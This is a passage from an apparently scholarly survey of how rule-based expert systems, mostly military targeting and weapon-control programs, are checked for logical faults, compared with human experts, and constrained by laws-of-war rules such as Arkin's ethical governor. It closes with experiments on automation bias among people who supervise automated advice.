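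In the health-care program, one rule concluded that a homeless patient would not be going home. Another marked a list of questions about the home as irrelevant for homeless patients, and "going home" was on that list. The program could therefore give two incompatible answers, "no" and "irrelevant", although the second rule never mentioned going home.

COVER also raised false alarms, including reports of missing rules where the designers had meant the program to do nothing. It would produce many such reports for an air-defence program that holds fire by default. Someone would have to go through the reports to find the few cases in which the ship should defend itself.

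Following every chain takes time. Preece and Shinghal estimate the number of paths as *bᵈ*, where *b* is the average number of conditions in a rule and *d* is the average length of a chain. With four conditions per rule, a chain of three gives 64 paths and a chain of ten gives about a million. The full check took hours on the largest of the five systems and seconds or minutes on the others. Those times would be acceptable for checking a weapon, provided its chains are equally short.

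These results don't show how many mistakes the checker missed. Rushby and Crow (1990) studied the same NASA program in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery* and also found real faults, but nobody knew how many the program contained. Other researchers have solved this problem by planting a known number of faults. Preece reports a University of Minnesota study that did this with a 41-rule program for making computer chips. A simple checker found 19 to 38 percent of the planted faults, depending on the stage of development at which they were introduced. Testers who chose cases from the program's requirements found 62 to 92 percent.

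That comparison is unfair to checkers, because the program was small enough to test exhaustively and the tool compared only pairs of rules. A study at the University of Savoie used a real aerospace program with 207 rules. Together, two static checkers and a test-case generator found at least 61 percent of the faults in each of three altered versions. Fewer than 29 percent of the detected faults were found by more than one tool, which is a good reason to use several. But up to 39 percent of the faults in a version may have escaped all three. Three versions are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but they suggest that a weapon's rules could pass every tool and still contain serious errors.

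### Searching for a forbidden outcome

All these checks look for faults in the rules' logic, and most need little knowledge of what the system is for. Engineers can also specify an outcome that must never happen and search for inputs that would produce it. Lockheed's EVA, another checker that Preece surveyed, let them declare certain facts incompatible. It then worked backward through the rules and reported any inputs that would lead to the forbidden combination.

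In the warship example, an engineer might forbid engaging an aircraft in a civilian corridor. Only rule 1 leads to "engage", and it requires the aircraft to be fast and not to answer. An aircraft in the corridor could meet both conditions, so the search would report case C. By the time of Preece's survey, Lockheed had stopped developing EVA and nobody was using it, partly because it was hard to move to other computers, though the idea did not depend on that software.

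Model checking extends this search to systems that change over time. The engineer describes the system as a set of states, lists the steps that lead from one state to another, and writes down a property that must always hold. The model checker follows every possible step from the starting state until it has visited every state the system can reach. If it finds a violation, it gives the engineer the sequence of steps that led to it.

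Consider a launcher with three variables: the target's identity (unknown, hostile or friendly), permission to fire (yes or no), and the missile (ready or fired). This gives 12 conceivable states. A new sensor report can change the identity at any time. One rule grants permission when the identity is hostile, and another fires the missile whenever there is permission. The launcher must never fire while the identity is friendly. A model checker would find this sequence:

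unknown → hostile → permission granted → corrected to friendly → missile fired

Neither rule withdrew the permission when the identity changed. A table of the two rules would not show a contradiction, because one rule sets the permission and the other fires the missile. If the engineer changes the second rule to also require that the identity be hostile when the missile is fired, the model checker visits all nine reachable states and finds no violation of the property. (The other three states have a fired missile without permission, which cannot happen.) However, the identity could still change to friendly a second after launch, while the missile is in the air.

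A realistic model can have too many states to search, so engineers simplify it, perhaps by recording a target's distance only as "near" or "far". The search then covers every state of the simplified model, but it will miss a fault that depends on the exact distance.

In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to ethical decisions. Their examples involved an unmanned aircraft whose decision-making program chose among plans using a ranking of ethical concerns supplied by people. They verified that the program would choose the most ethical plan available, according to its own information. The proof took the ranking as given, and it did not establish that the program's information was correct. If the aircraft had recorded a field as empty when walkers were in it, an emergency landing there could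 still satisfy the verified property.

There is less evidence on how well such methods work on rule bases in practice. In his survey, Preece lists four attempts to adapt verification techniques from ordinary software to rules that work as step-by-step procedures. Only IBM's had succeeded on an industrial-sized program. In 2001 he knew of no data on how well formal proof found faults in expert systems.

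### Rules of engagement that a computer can read

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when military forces may start or continue fighting. In *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, Sanders (2009), a US Navy officer, proposed putting them into an expert system. He argued that missile defence leaves people time only to override the system, so a computer should do all the checking and enforcement of policy. TATR's users could spend an afternoon questioning a target list, but under Sanders's proposal a contradiction in the rules might affect a launch before anyone noticed it, so the commander would depend much more on checks made in advance.

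Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues (2023) built REGARD, a working system of this type, to protect computer networks. An automated planner proposes a response to an attack, and REGARD compares it with rules the network's administrators wrote. REGARD can allow the response or substitute another, including a refusal. Arkin's ethical governor uses a similar filter for weapons.

REGARD includes a procedure for resolving conflicts between its rules, and Panigrahi and colleagues demonstrated the system on a web application and a network-management system. Resolving a conflict during operation ensures that the program gets an answer, but it does not replace finding the conflict beforehand. In case C, if rule 1 automatically took priority, the program would promptly decide to fire on the airliner, and the commander might never learn that the orders conflicted.

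They also acknowledge that responding to an attack takes judgment, because some actions are more provocative than others. Network defence is a reasonable place to try writing such judgments into rules, since a wrongly blocked user can usually get access back, but the results do not transfer easily to lethal force.

### What a proof leaves open

A rule base with a single rule, "engage every aircraft", would pass all the static checks because it has no contradictions, redundant rules, loops or gaps. A search for forbidden outcomes would catch it, but only if someone had forbidden engaging civilians and had given the program a way to represent them.

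Sanders's glossary defines a correct system as one that always behaves as its specification requires, and says it "does the right thing all the time". The second claim does not follow if the specification is wrong. Preece thought it would rarely be possible to ensure that a formal specification stated users' needs completely and correctly, and he recommended combining proof with test cases and trials in the operational environment.

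Checks by tools like COVER also depend on the inference engine working as described. If the engine tries rules in a different order from the one assumed in the check, the finished weapon may behave differently from the rule base that passed.

A proof also has to take the inputs as given. An engineer could prove that a ship never engages an aircraft marked as friendly, but that would protect a friendly aircraft only if the ship's sensors and crew had marked it correctly.

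## Comparing an expert system's advice with that of human experts

A rule base can pass every logical check and still recommend the wrong drug or target. Developers therefore usually test the program by running it on a set of cases and asking specialists to judge its recommendations.

The simplest version of this test has two weaknesses. Judges who know that an answer came from a computer may mark it down because they distrust computers, or mark it up because they helped write the rules. Also, if specialists approve of 65 percent of a program's answers, that score could be poor or excellent, depending on how often they approve of each other's. In the standard design, which deals with both problems, evaluators give the same cases to the program and to several people, put all the answers into the same format, and have outside specialists mark them without knowing who wrote which.

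### The MYCIN trial

MYCIN's developers had already run an unblinded evaluation on blood infections. The results were encouraging but hard to interpret, because the judges disagreed about the best treatment and may have been biased. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a blinded trial on meningitis, an infection around the brain, in which the task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism.

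A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford worked from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student. They could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment the hospital had given was the tenth set of prescriptions.

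Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on treating meningitis, acted as judges. For each case they wrote their own recommendation and then rated the ten prescriptions. They counted a prescription as acceptable if they thought it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative. With ten cases, ten prescribers and eight judges, this produced 800 ratings, 80 for each prescriber.

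| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

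MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. In a statistical test, the ten prescribers differed by more than chance would explain, probably largely because of the gap between the student and everyone else. This does not show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. The trial supports the conclusion that a rule-based program prescribed about as well as good specialists on these ten cases, which is still impressive.

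Yu and colleagues attributed this partly to the program's thoroughness. Once someone had added a rare disease to the program, it never overlooked that disease, and one case required knowing about a drug combination that only recent journals recommended. The developers had also used hundreds of patients' records from three hospitals. A targeting program could be just as thorough, but its developers would struggle to find hundreds of past attacks with known results.

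### When the experts disagree

The judges accepted 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions and, on average, 55.5 percent of the faculty specialists', so MYCIN did well by comparison. The specialists' low rate also means that many cases had no answer that every judge would accept.

In one case of bacterial meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four of the eight judges had recommended the same. The other four wanted a second drug as well until the laboratory identified the organism, and they marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. Because MYCIN needed approval from at least five judges, the case counted against it, although penicillin was effective against the organism. In the other two cases that MYCIN lost, it also chose one effective drug when most of the judges wanted two.

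The trial therefore had two standards of correctness, both flawed. Checking only whether the treatment covered the organism rewards heavy prescribing. The hospital's own doctors never missed a treatable organism, but in eight of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. The judges took account of overprescribing, but their approval also depended on how much extra toxicity each would accept to guard against an unlikely organism, a judgment that more facts about the patient would not settle.

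Targeting officers can disagree about how sure they need to be before an attack. A program whose advice matches that of most officers reflects the majority's view of acceptable risk, but a percentage score for agreement does not show what that view is.

### TATR had no comparable trial

The targeteers who worked on TATR could not give an independent opinion of it, because its rules were partly their own. Callero and colleagues reported in 1982 that other targeteers had reviewed the program and "generally concurred" with its approach and key factors. Their agreement gives the program some outside support, but an officer can agree that fuel, aircraft and distance matter and still reject the program's conclusions.

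In a sample run in the same publication, three aircraft attacked the above-ground fuel tanks at Parchim airfield, with an estimated 0.75 chance of destroying them. The cut-off was 0.70, so the program counted the tanks as destroyed and reduced the whole airfield's threat score from 1,728 to zero, although Parchim still had 117 aircraft and four undamaged underground fuel stores. At another airfield, Mirow, only two of three planned aircraft reached the munitions sites. The chance of destroying the sites fell from 0.71 to 0.57, so the program treated them as unharmed.

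Callero and his co-authors acknowledged that the program's numerical relationships were so simple that they "probably provide poor representations of real situations". By 1984 the team had dropped the threat score.

The RAND team set out to test whether an expert system would improve targeting. The abstract of its 1981 paper mentions early experiments but gives no results. The 1982 and 1984 publications contain no scored comparison of TATR's target lists with those of officers. According to Callero and colleagues, the final version still needed development to improve its performance, and it left out the escorts and the aircraft for suppressing air defences that a real attack would need.

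RAND could have given ten airfield problems to TATR and several targeteers, and asked officers from other commands to mark the plans blind. Finding qualified judges would have been harder. The MYCIN judges were authorities on a disease that doctors treat every year. Nobody had comparable experience of the war TATR was designed for, and Callero's team expected that the Air Force would largely have to learn how to fight it as it went along. Officers with experience of exercises could have caught plans that broke policy or wasted aircraft, but they could not have known whether bombing the fuel or the munitions would keep more enemy aircraft on the ground.

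Other military projects had to use whatever experts were available. *Artificial intelligence*, a study project on Army planning, describes an expert system for corps operations based on the expertise of a group of students at the Army War College. Comparing the system's plans with the students' could show that they were similar, but not that any of the plans would have won.

### TEMPLAR and the Navy's threat ratings

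TEMPLAR's task was larger than TATR's. It helped planners write the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft and weapons across a theatre of war. The contract named the planners at the Ninth Air Force as the experts, and TRW found that the planners' methods were largely undocumented. The contract also required so much paperwork in the first year that the team had no time to build large prototypes to validate the program's knowledge.

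TRW called the project a success because it showed that artificial intelligence could be applied to the problem, and the Air Force accepted the software in October 1988. TRW's report divides the testing into technical evaluation, demonstration and final acceptance. Acceptance does not show that the program's plans are as good as those of experienced planners. Showing that would require a comparison with human experts, like the one in MYCIN's evaluation.

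The US Navy measured how well decision aids agreed with officers. It made such aids a priority after the USS *Stark* failed to identify a threat and the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988. Experienced personnel found one early program for ranking threats too simple, so researchers studied how officers did the job. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) lists 18 cues that officers used, weighted by how often and how early they consulted each one. The six most important were the aircraft's origin, its identification signal, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from a civilian air lane, and radar emissions.

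The researchers turned these findings into a rule-based program. It starts with a template for a type of aircraft, such as an airliner. The template contains a baseline threat rating and the expected value of each cue. The program then checks the six main cues and adjusts the rating. In coastal waters, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. If all six cues are as expected, the program stops. Otherwise it checks the other cues until the aircraft fits the template again or no cues are left.

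Liebhaber and Feher compared the program's ratings with those of 17 experienced officers and found a correlation of 0.708, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The program's ratings therefore accounted for about half of the variation in the officers' ratings (0.708² ≈ 0.5). The reported significance level (p = 0.022) implies that the comparison used only about ten data points, presumably ten aircraft. The program also performed within the range of the individual officers, although that is easier when the officers differ widely.

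A high correlation can also hide a dangerous error. Suppose officers rate four aircraft 1, 2, 4 and 6, and a program rates them 3, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is perfect because the program always adds two. This does no harm if the program only lists aircraft in order of priority. But if a ship fires at any aircraft rated above 5, it would fire at one aircraft using the officers' ratings and two using the program's.

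### From agreement to safety

Even perfect agreement would not show that the Navy's program was safe, because the program could reproduce the officers' mistakes. Liebhaber and Feher found that when data conflicted with officers' first idea of an aircraft, the officers fitted the data into the template they already had. In about 36 percent of cases with unexpected data, they offered an explanation for it. The researchers found no evidence that officers switched to a different template, and they designed the program to follow the same process. If officers take an airliner for an attacker and explain away its altitude, a program that makes the same mistake will score well for agreement.

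The researchers wanted a threat-assessment system to help users avoid this sort of bias and to produce a priority list that closely matched lists made by people. It cannot do both when those people were biased. There is also some evidence that matching experienced officers is a modest standard. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues found that expert Navy officers periodically lost track of the situation in demanding test scenarios, but attributed this partly to existing equipment.

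TEMPLAR shows how a program and its planners could share an error without anyone's judgment being at fault. TRW took the program's fuel calculations from the simplified ones in the planners' spreadsheets, partly because these were compatible with everything else the planners had told them. If the spreadsheets underestimated fuel use, the program and the planners would agree on an unworkable mission. Testing in a simulator does not necessarily avoid the problem. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* also drew on research into the cues that officers use, so a program built on those cues may score well in its simulations for the same reason that it agrees with officers.

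The result of a comparison also depends on which cases are chosen. Every patient in the MYCIN trial had meningitis, so the trial could not show how MYCIN would handle a patient with another disease, such as cholera, on which it gave mistaken advice. Yu and his co-authors deliberately chose difficult cases, and thought the judges would have agreed more on routine ones. Routine cases can make a poor program look good. If 990 of 1,000 tracks are obvious airliners, a program that calls everything an airliner will agree with competent officers at least 99 percent of the time while missing every attack.

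Averages can also hide the worst mistakes. In the MYCIN trial, the highest-rated faculty specialist missed a treatable organism in one case, while the lowest-rated one missed none. In the average rating, a prescription that left out a precautionary second drug counted the same as one that left a deadly infection untreated. Ten cases are also too few to find rare failures. A program that fails badly in one case out of ten has about a 35 percent chance of getting through ten randomly chosen cases without such a failure, and one that fails badly in one case out of a hundred has about a 90 percent chance. Yu's team acknowledged the small sample and said that testing on several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence.

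Doctors, at least, tend to find out who was right. In the trial's case of tuberculous meningitis, five of the nine human prescribers gave no drugs or drugs that do not work against tuberculosis, while MYCIN's treatment did cover it. If the evaluators had taken the majority view of those nine as the correct answer, they would have marked MYCIN wrong. They could tell that it was right because the cause of the illness was eventually identified.

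Such confirmation is often unavailable in war. A ship's crew that holds fire on an approaching aircraft may never learn whether the pilot meant to attack, and after an air strike nobody may be able to say who was in the building. Evaluators can then only compare the program's advice with the officers' opinions, so a program that correctly disagreed with the officers would be marked wrong.

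## Simulated weapons with the laws of war written as rules

A program that copies officers' judgments will also copy their mistakes. Some researchers have therefore written programs that instead check each proposed attack against rules taken from the laws of war.

The best-known example is the ethical governor, a rule-based component that sits between an armed robot's control software and its weapons. It checks a proposed use of force against legal and operational limits and can block it. The component is named after the device that kept steam engines from running too fast. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a prototype in 2009, after work at Georgia Tech funded by the US Army Research Office.

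### How the governor checks an attack

The governor has two kinds of rules, which its designers call constraints. Prohibitions forbid certain attacks and come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Obligations come from the rules of engagement for a particular mission, for example "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Each constraint has an explanation in English for the operator and a logical form for the program. The logical form of the prohibition on attacking cultural property is:

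TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If both parts are true, the governor blocks the attack. The full set of conditions for firing, in the order the program checks them, is:

1. Someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need for the attack.
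2. The robot's certainty about the target is above a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. No prohibition applies.
4. At least one obligation applies.
5. Some available weapon and release point would keep civilian harm within the limit for that target.

The fourth condition makes the governor stricter than the law, which permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them. If an officer forgets to list tanks among the mission's targets, the robot will not attack tanks.

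The third condition is less cautious. A prohibition applies only if the robot has evidence for every part of it, so a shrine gets no protection if it is missing from the map and the sensors do not recognise it. A stricter rule would also require evidence that somebody had surveyed the area and found no protected sites.

### Choosing a weapon and release point

For the fifth check, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards the points where a release would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least "carnage", an estimate that covers casualties and damage to buildings. If the carnage is still too high for the target's importance, the governor tries the next most effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack.

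The designers invented figures for each weapon. These are the ones for an attack on a small convoy:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of damage to buildings | Radius of harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 feet | 1 foot |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 feet | 20 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 500 feet | 2,000 feet |

Because the search stops at the first acceptable weapon, it may miss a less harmful one. If a GBU-12 would kill one civilian and the limit allowed this, the governor would choose the bomb without checking whether Hellfires could destroy the convoy without harming any civilians. Four Hellfires would destroy the convoy about 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴, if each missile's chance is independent), so a commander might still prefer the bomb. But the duty to take precautions requires that comparison, and the published procedure omits it.

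The limit on civilian harm depends on the target's military importance, scored from 1 to 5. A score of 1 allows no harm, 2 allows low harm, 3 and 4 allow medium harm, and 5 allows high harm. No category of harm therefore rules out an attack on a target that scores 5, although the law forbids excessive harm however valuable the target is. The designers called these values purely hypothetical, and anyone building a real weapon would have to replace them.

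### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's team ran the governor in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. A simulated drone with four Hellfires and two GBU-12s patrolled an area with two zones where it could attack. The team set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

The first of two published scenarios was based on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the scenario, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The program treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark, and the governor blocked the attack.

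In the second scenario, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a GBU-12 would damage neither building, and it permitted the attack although the people in the taxi might die. The team had given targets in the area an importance score of 2. If the score had been 1, the governor would have had to block the same attack.

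According to the invented figures, a GBU-12 can harm civilians at four times the distance at which it damages buildings, so the people inside the apartment building could be at risk even if the building was not. The published account gives no distances and mentions only the taxi's occupants as possible casualties.

In these runs, the program gave the intended answer in two situations its builders had chosen. The team published no error rate and no comparison with soldiers or military lawyers. It supplied the map of protected sites, the weapon data, the importance of the targets and the table of acceptable harm. It also made what it called a major assumption, that robots would eventually be able to identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle and report how certain each identification was. Identifying the target may well be the hardest part on a real battlefield.

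### Overriding the governor

A companion report, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), describes a "responsibility advisor" for the people who use the robot. Before a mission, the operator reads and accepts each obligation, reviews any prohibitions that have changed since training, and types their name to accept responsibility.

During the mission, one operator can stop an attack at once. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, are needed to permit an attack that the governor has blocked, and the system reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wise to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system could err only by not firing.

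The proposed logic uses one override signal for both purposes:

| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| do not fire | off | weapon cannot fire |
| do not fire | on | weapon can fire |
| fire | off | weapon can fire |
| fire | on | weapon cannot fire |

The override signal reverses the governor's current decision, which could be dangerous if the signal stays on. Suppose an operator uses it to stop a permitted attack, and the target then drives up to a hospital. The governor's decision changes to "do not fire", and the override turns this into "can fire". The two-person rule should prevent this, but only if the software checks for a second person again when the governor's decision changes. Separate signals for "stop" and "permit", with "stop" always taking priority, would be safer.

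To test the advisor, an experimenter posed as an inexperienced user and tried to start two missions. The advisor displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions both times. Experiments were still under way on whether the advisor made users more likely to follow the law. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers who hand in a project like this get "little or no feedback", and that he did not know whether the Defense Department would use it.

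### Turning proportionality into arithmetic

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) sets out a more detailed design based on the steps NATO commanders follow to plan an attack. The device lists the possible attacks, each a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery, and removes those aimed at unlawful targets. It then predicts the possible results of each remaining attack and scores every result for military advantage and for its effect on civilians. To get the expected score for an attack, it multiplies each score by the probability of that result and adds up the products.

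Every attack then has to pass five tests:

- Choice of target: no other attack offers the same advantage with less harm to civilians.
- Proportionality: the harm is not excessive compared with the advantage.
- Minimisation: no other attack has a better ratio of advantage to harm.
- Goals: the attack achieves at least what the commander asked for.
- Treaties: no treaty forbids the weapon or the way the attack would use it.

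The device ranks the attacks that pass by military advantage. An earlier paper by the same researchers, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, gives the proportionality test in its simplest form:

incidental harm ÷ military advantage ≤ *p*

Here *p* is the highest acceptable ratio. (The 2023 paper rewrites the test in terms of civilian well-being. Read literally, its formula would reject an attack for offering too much military advantage. This is presumably a slip, but a programmer could copy it.)

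Suppose an enemy command post is worth 25 points and a bomb has an 80 percent chance of destroying it, so the expected advantage is 20. The bomb would also wreck the workshop next door and kill the ten people who work there if they are inside. Analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that they are, so the expected number of deaths is 3. The commander has set *p* at 0.2.

| Value of the post | Chance that the workers are inside | Expected advantage | Expected deaths | Ratio | Verdict |
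|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30% | 20 | 3 | 0.15 | lawful |
| 25 | 40% | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | lawful |
| 25 | 50% | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | unlawful |
| 15 | 30% | 12 | 3 | 0.25 | unlawful |

The verdict changes once the chance that the workers are inside rises above 40 percent, and analysts may not be able to tell 30 percent from 50. The last row uses the same evidence about the workshop as the first, but an officer who values the post at 15 gets the opposite verdict. The law doesn't specify the value of the post or the limit of 0.2.

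The model also leaves out results that are too unlikely to have a "reasonable chance" of happening. Suppose the bomb has a 1 percent chance of going astray and killing 500 people at a school. Including this risk would add about 5 expected deaths and raise the ratio in the first row from 0.15 to about 0.4. But if the programmer has set the cut-off at 2 percent, the model ignores the risk to the school and still counts the attack as lawful.

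The tests can also conflict. For example, a commander might require an advantage of at least 5 and have only two possible attacks. The smaller attack offers an advantage of 2 with 0.1 expected deaths, and the larger offers 10 with 2 expected deaths. Only the smaller attack passes the minimisation test, because its ratio is better, and only the larger passes the goals test. The device would therefore report that no lawful attack could achieve the goal, although the larger attack passes the proportionality test and no less harmful attack would achieve the goal. Running the goals test first would fix this.

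Zurek and colleagues present a design, not a working weapon. They assume somebody can build the parts that list possible attacks, recognise unlawful targets and predict results. They think the main difficulty is scoring advantage and harm, and that comparing the scores is easier. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), a short conference paper, reports an experimental verification of a formal model of this kind. Such an experiment can show that a program applies its formulas as intended, but not that its scores, such as 25 points for a command post, are correct.

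### Whether rules can express "excessive" and "doubt"

Critics of such models object that the law sets no fixed ratio between civilian lives and military advantage. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided in the circumstances. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) gives three reasons why following the laws of war is harder for a machine than it may seem: the variety of the rules, shifts in meaning, and the need for "global reasoning". The last resembles McCarthy's doubt that if-then rules could represent common sense.

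Zurek and colleagues accept part of this objection. Any commander would rather cause five civilian deaths than ten, and a simple formula can express that. It is much less clear how to weigh a farmer's death against a health worker's, or whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. But they point out that commanders could not state their exact weights either. Reasonable commanders disagree, and the law accepts any judgment that is not unreasonable, so a program would only need to stay within that range.

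That is a good answer to anyone who demands a single correct number, but somebody would still have to decide where the reasonable range ends. A low weight on civilian lives in a program also affects every attack by every weapon that uses it, while a commander with an unusually low regard for civilians affects only the attacks he plans.

Lucas (2013), a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School, argued that the debate about artificial moral reasoning was unnecessary because machines need only operate reliably, safely and in full conformity with the law. His argument is persuasive for a rule against bombing hospitals but less so for proportionality, because following the proportionality rule seems to require the moral judgment in dispute.

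As a compromise, a person could score the advantage and the harm while the program does the arithmetic and compares the options. Zurek and colleagues allow for this, and the Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022) announced a weighting model meant for decision-support systems. The commander would still make the value judgment, and others could see and challenge it. The Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) warns that reliance on such systems may weaken commanders' judgment and lead to attacks that an algorithm appears to justify but the law forbids. The compromise reduces this danger only if the commander works out the scores independently instead of approving ones that the program suggests.

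Doubt about who is a civilian raises a similar problem. The law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but doesn't say how much doubt is enough. Arkin's governor uses a fixed threshold of certainty instead. If the threshold is 90 percent and the robot's estimates are accurate, ten of every 100 people it identifies as combatants with exactly 90 percent certainty will be civilians. Raising the threshold endangers fewer civilians but lets more combatants go.

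Zurek and colleagues expect that machines will soon be able to tell military aircraft from civilian ones, but think it will be harder to recognise a civilian who is taking a direct part in the fighting. A man with a rifle near a road may be preparing an ambush or guarding his sheep, and a clearer image of the rifle would not show which he is doing.

### Arkin's case against the human soldier

Arkin accepts that identifying targets is hard, but points out that it is hard for soldiers too, and he expects that robots may eventually do it better. He and his colleagues also argue that a robot does not need to defend itself. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that does not stop, whereas a robot could hold its fire until the threat was certain, even if waiting meant its own destruction. They think an ethical robot would have to put civilian lives first.

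In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller (2022) likewise compare these weapons with human soldiers, and call scholars who insist the weapons can never comply with the law "techno-pessimists". The comparison is fair, since an army that does not use robots will use people, who also kill civilians by mistake. But Arkin's simulations had no human participants, so they provide no evidence that the governor would do better. A remotely piloted drone can also wait without risking its operator's life, so this advantage does not depend on letting the machine decide.

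The British computer scientist Noel Sharkey, a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, has objected that robots lack the sensors and common sense to tell civilians from combatants, and that proportionality needs human judgment. Arkin's main reply on identification is that the technology will improve and that the governor is designed to use it when it does. He may be right, but his simulations cannot show this because he assumed accurate identification when he ran them. Sharkey's objection is weaker where a weapon's task is as narrow as telling types of aircraft apart.

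The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the problem of a "responsibility gap". If a machine learns as it operates, its operator may be unable to predict what it will do, and it would be unjust to blame the operator for its actions. Arkin and colleagues replied that the governor's constraints do not change during a mission, and that the operator would have to review any changes between missions. They also quoted Matthias's remark that people can always check and correct a system that represents its facts and rules symbolically.

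This reply works well for a pure expert system, but less well when a learned system supplies the facts. If a neural network labels an ambulance as a troop carrier, anyone can read the rule that permitted the attack, but the operator may have had no way to foresee the mislabeling. Operators who type in their name before the mission accept blame for such errors but gain no more control over them.

### Rules as a check on learned systems

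Engineers are nevertheless likely to combine learned components with explicit rules. Zurek and colleagues suggest using the learned components to interpret sensor data and predict results, and the rules to apply the legal tests. A governor can also check the output of a learned controller, because it uses only the proposed action and the evidence about the target. REGARD already works this way in network defence.

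The Naval Postgraduate School's Ethical Control project applies similar methods to unmanned vehicles. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report for the arms manufacturer Raytheon, describes how staff write the mission orders in a form that people and computers can both read, check them for logical consistency, and test them in simulation, repeating these steps until the orders are ready. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, the aim is to make commanders confident that the vehicles will follow orders and do nothing forbidden.

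*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, an undated project sheet from the Naval Postgraduate School, says that the team had demonstrated its concepts in tests and simulation and was working towards field experiments. The project's scenarios include finding a sailor who has fallen overboard and escorting refugees in a lifeboat. A consistency check could show that an order to escort the lifeboat to port conflicts with an order to stay out of coastal waters, but not whether the people in the boat are refugees or attackers.

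The newest proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), is broader and further from use. It would register each AI system, including autonomous weapons, in a legal registry that ties it to a responsible person or organisation. As the system operates, software would check each action against machine-readable legal instruments, which in military use could include the mission plan. Existing safety tools, such as NVIDIA's platform for confining AI agents, limit what a program can reach, but Blycha and colleagues argue that these limits do not establish who gave the program authority to act. They list empirical validation as an open question.

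A registry could help investigators find out who was responsible for an unlawful attack. Preventing the attack is harder, because a rule layer depends on the facts it receives. Suppose a drone has a perfectly written rule against attacking ambulances, but its image recogniser misses 2 percent of them. The rule then fails to protect 1 ambulance in 50. If the drone also checks for a radio beacon, which 10 percent of ambulances lack, and the two kinds of failure are independent, only 1 in 500 goes unrecognised. But if the ambulances the recogniser misses tend to be the ones without beacons, perhaps because the same explosion damaged both their markings and their beacons, the figure could be close to 1 in 50 again.

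## Experiments on people who supervise automated advice

Militaries often justify using an imperfect targeting program on the grounds that a person approves each recommendation. If a drone's software mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, an officer looking at the same video may see the red cross. But the officer may also miss the error, or notice it and be unwilling to overrule the program.

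Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a danger because the system gave no alarm. The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgment.

### Redirecting missiles in flight

In the early 2000s, the US Navy was designing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller could redirect to a new target in flight. One strike might involve 128 missiles, too many for a person to search through unaided. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the computer should recommend a missile or only show the options.

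The experiment used a ten-level scale of automation, on which the computer gives no help at level 1 and decides and acts alone at level 10. It compared level 1 with level 2, at which the computer offered suggestions. The participants were 64 engineering students who had about 90 minutes of training and passed a quiz. Each solved two problems on paper, using a grid that showed which missiles could reach a new target and how long the controller had to redirect them. For one problem, the grid also had shaded circles ranking three candidate missiles. The ranking was based on flight time, the priorities of missiles and targets, and how long each missile could circle. Half the students also had intelligence that the algorithm could not use and that made its ranking wrong.

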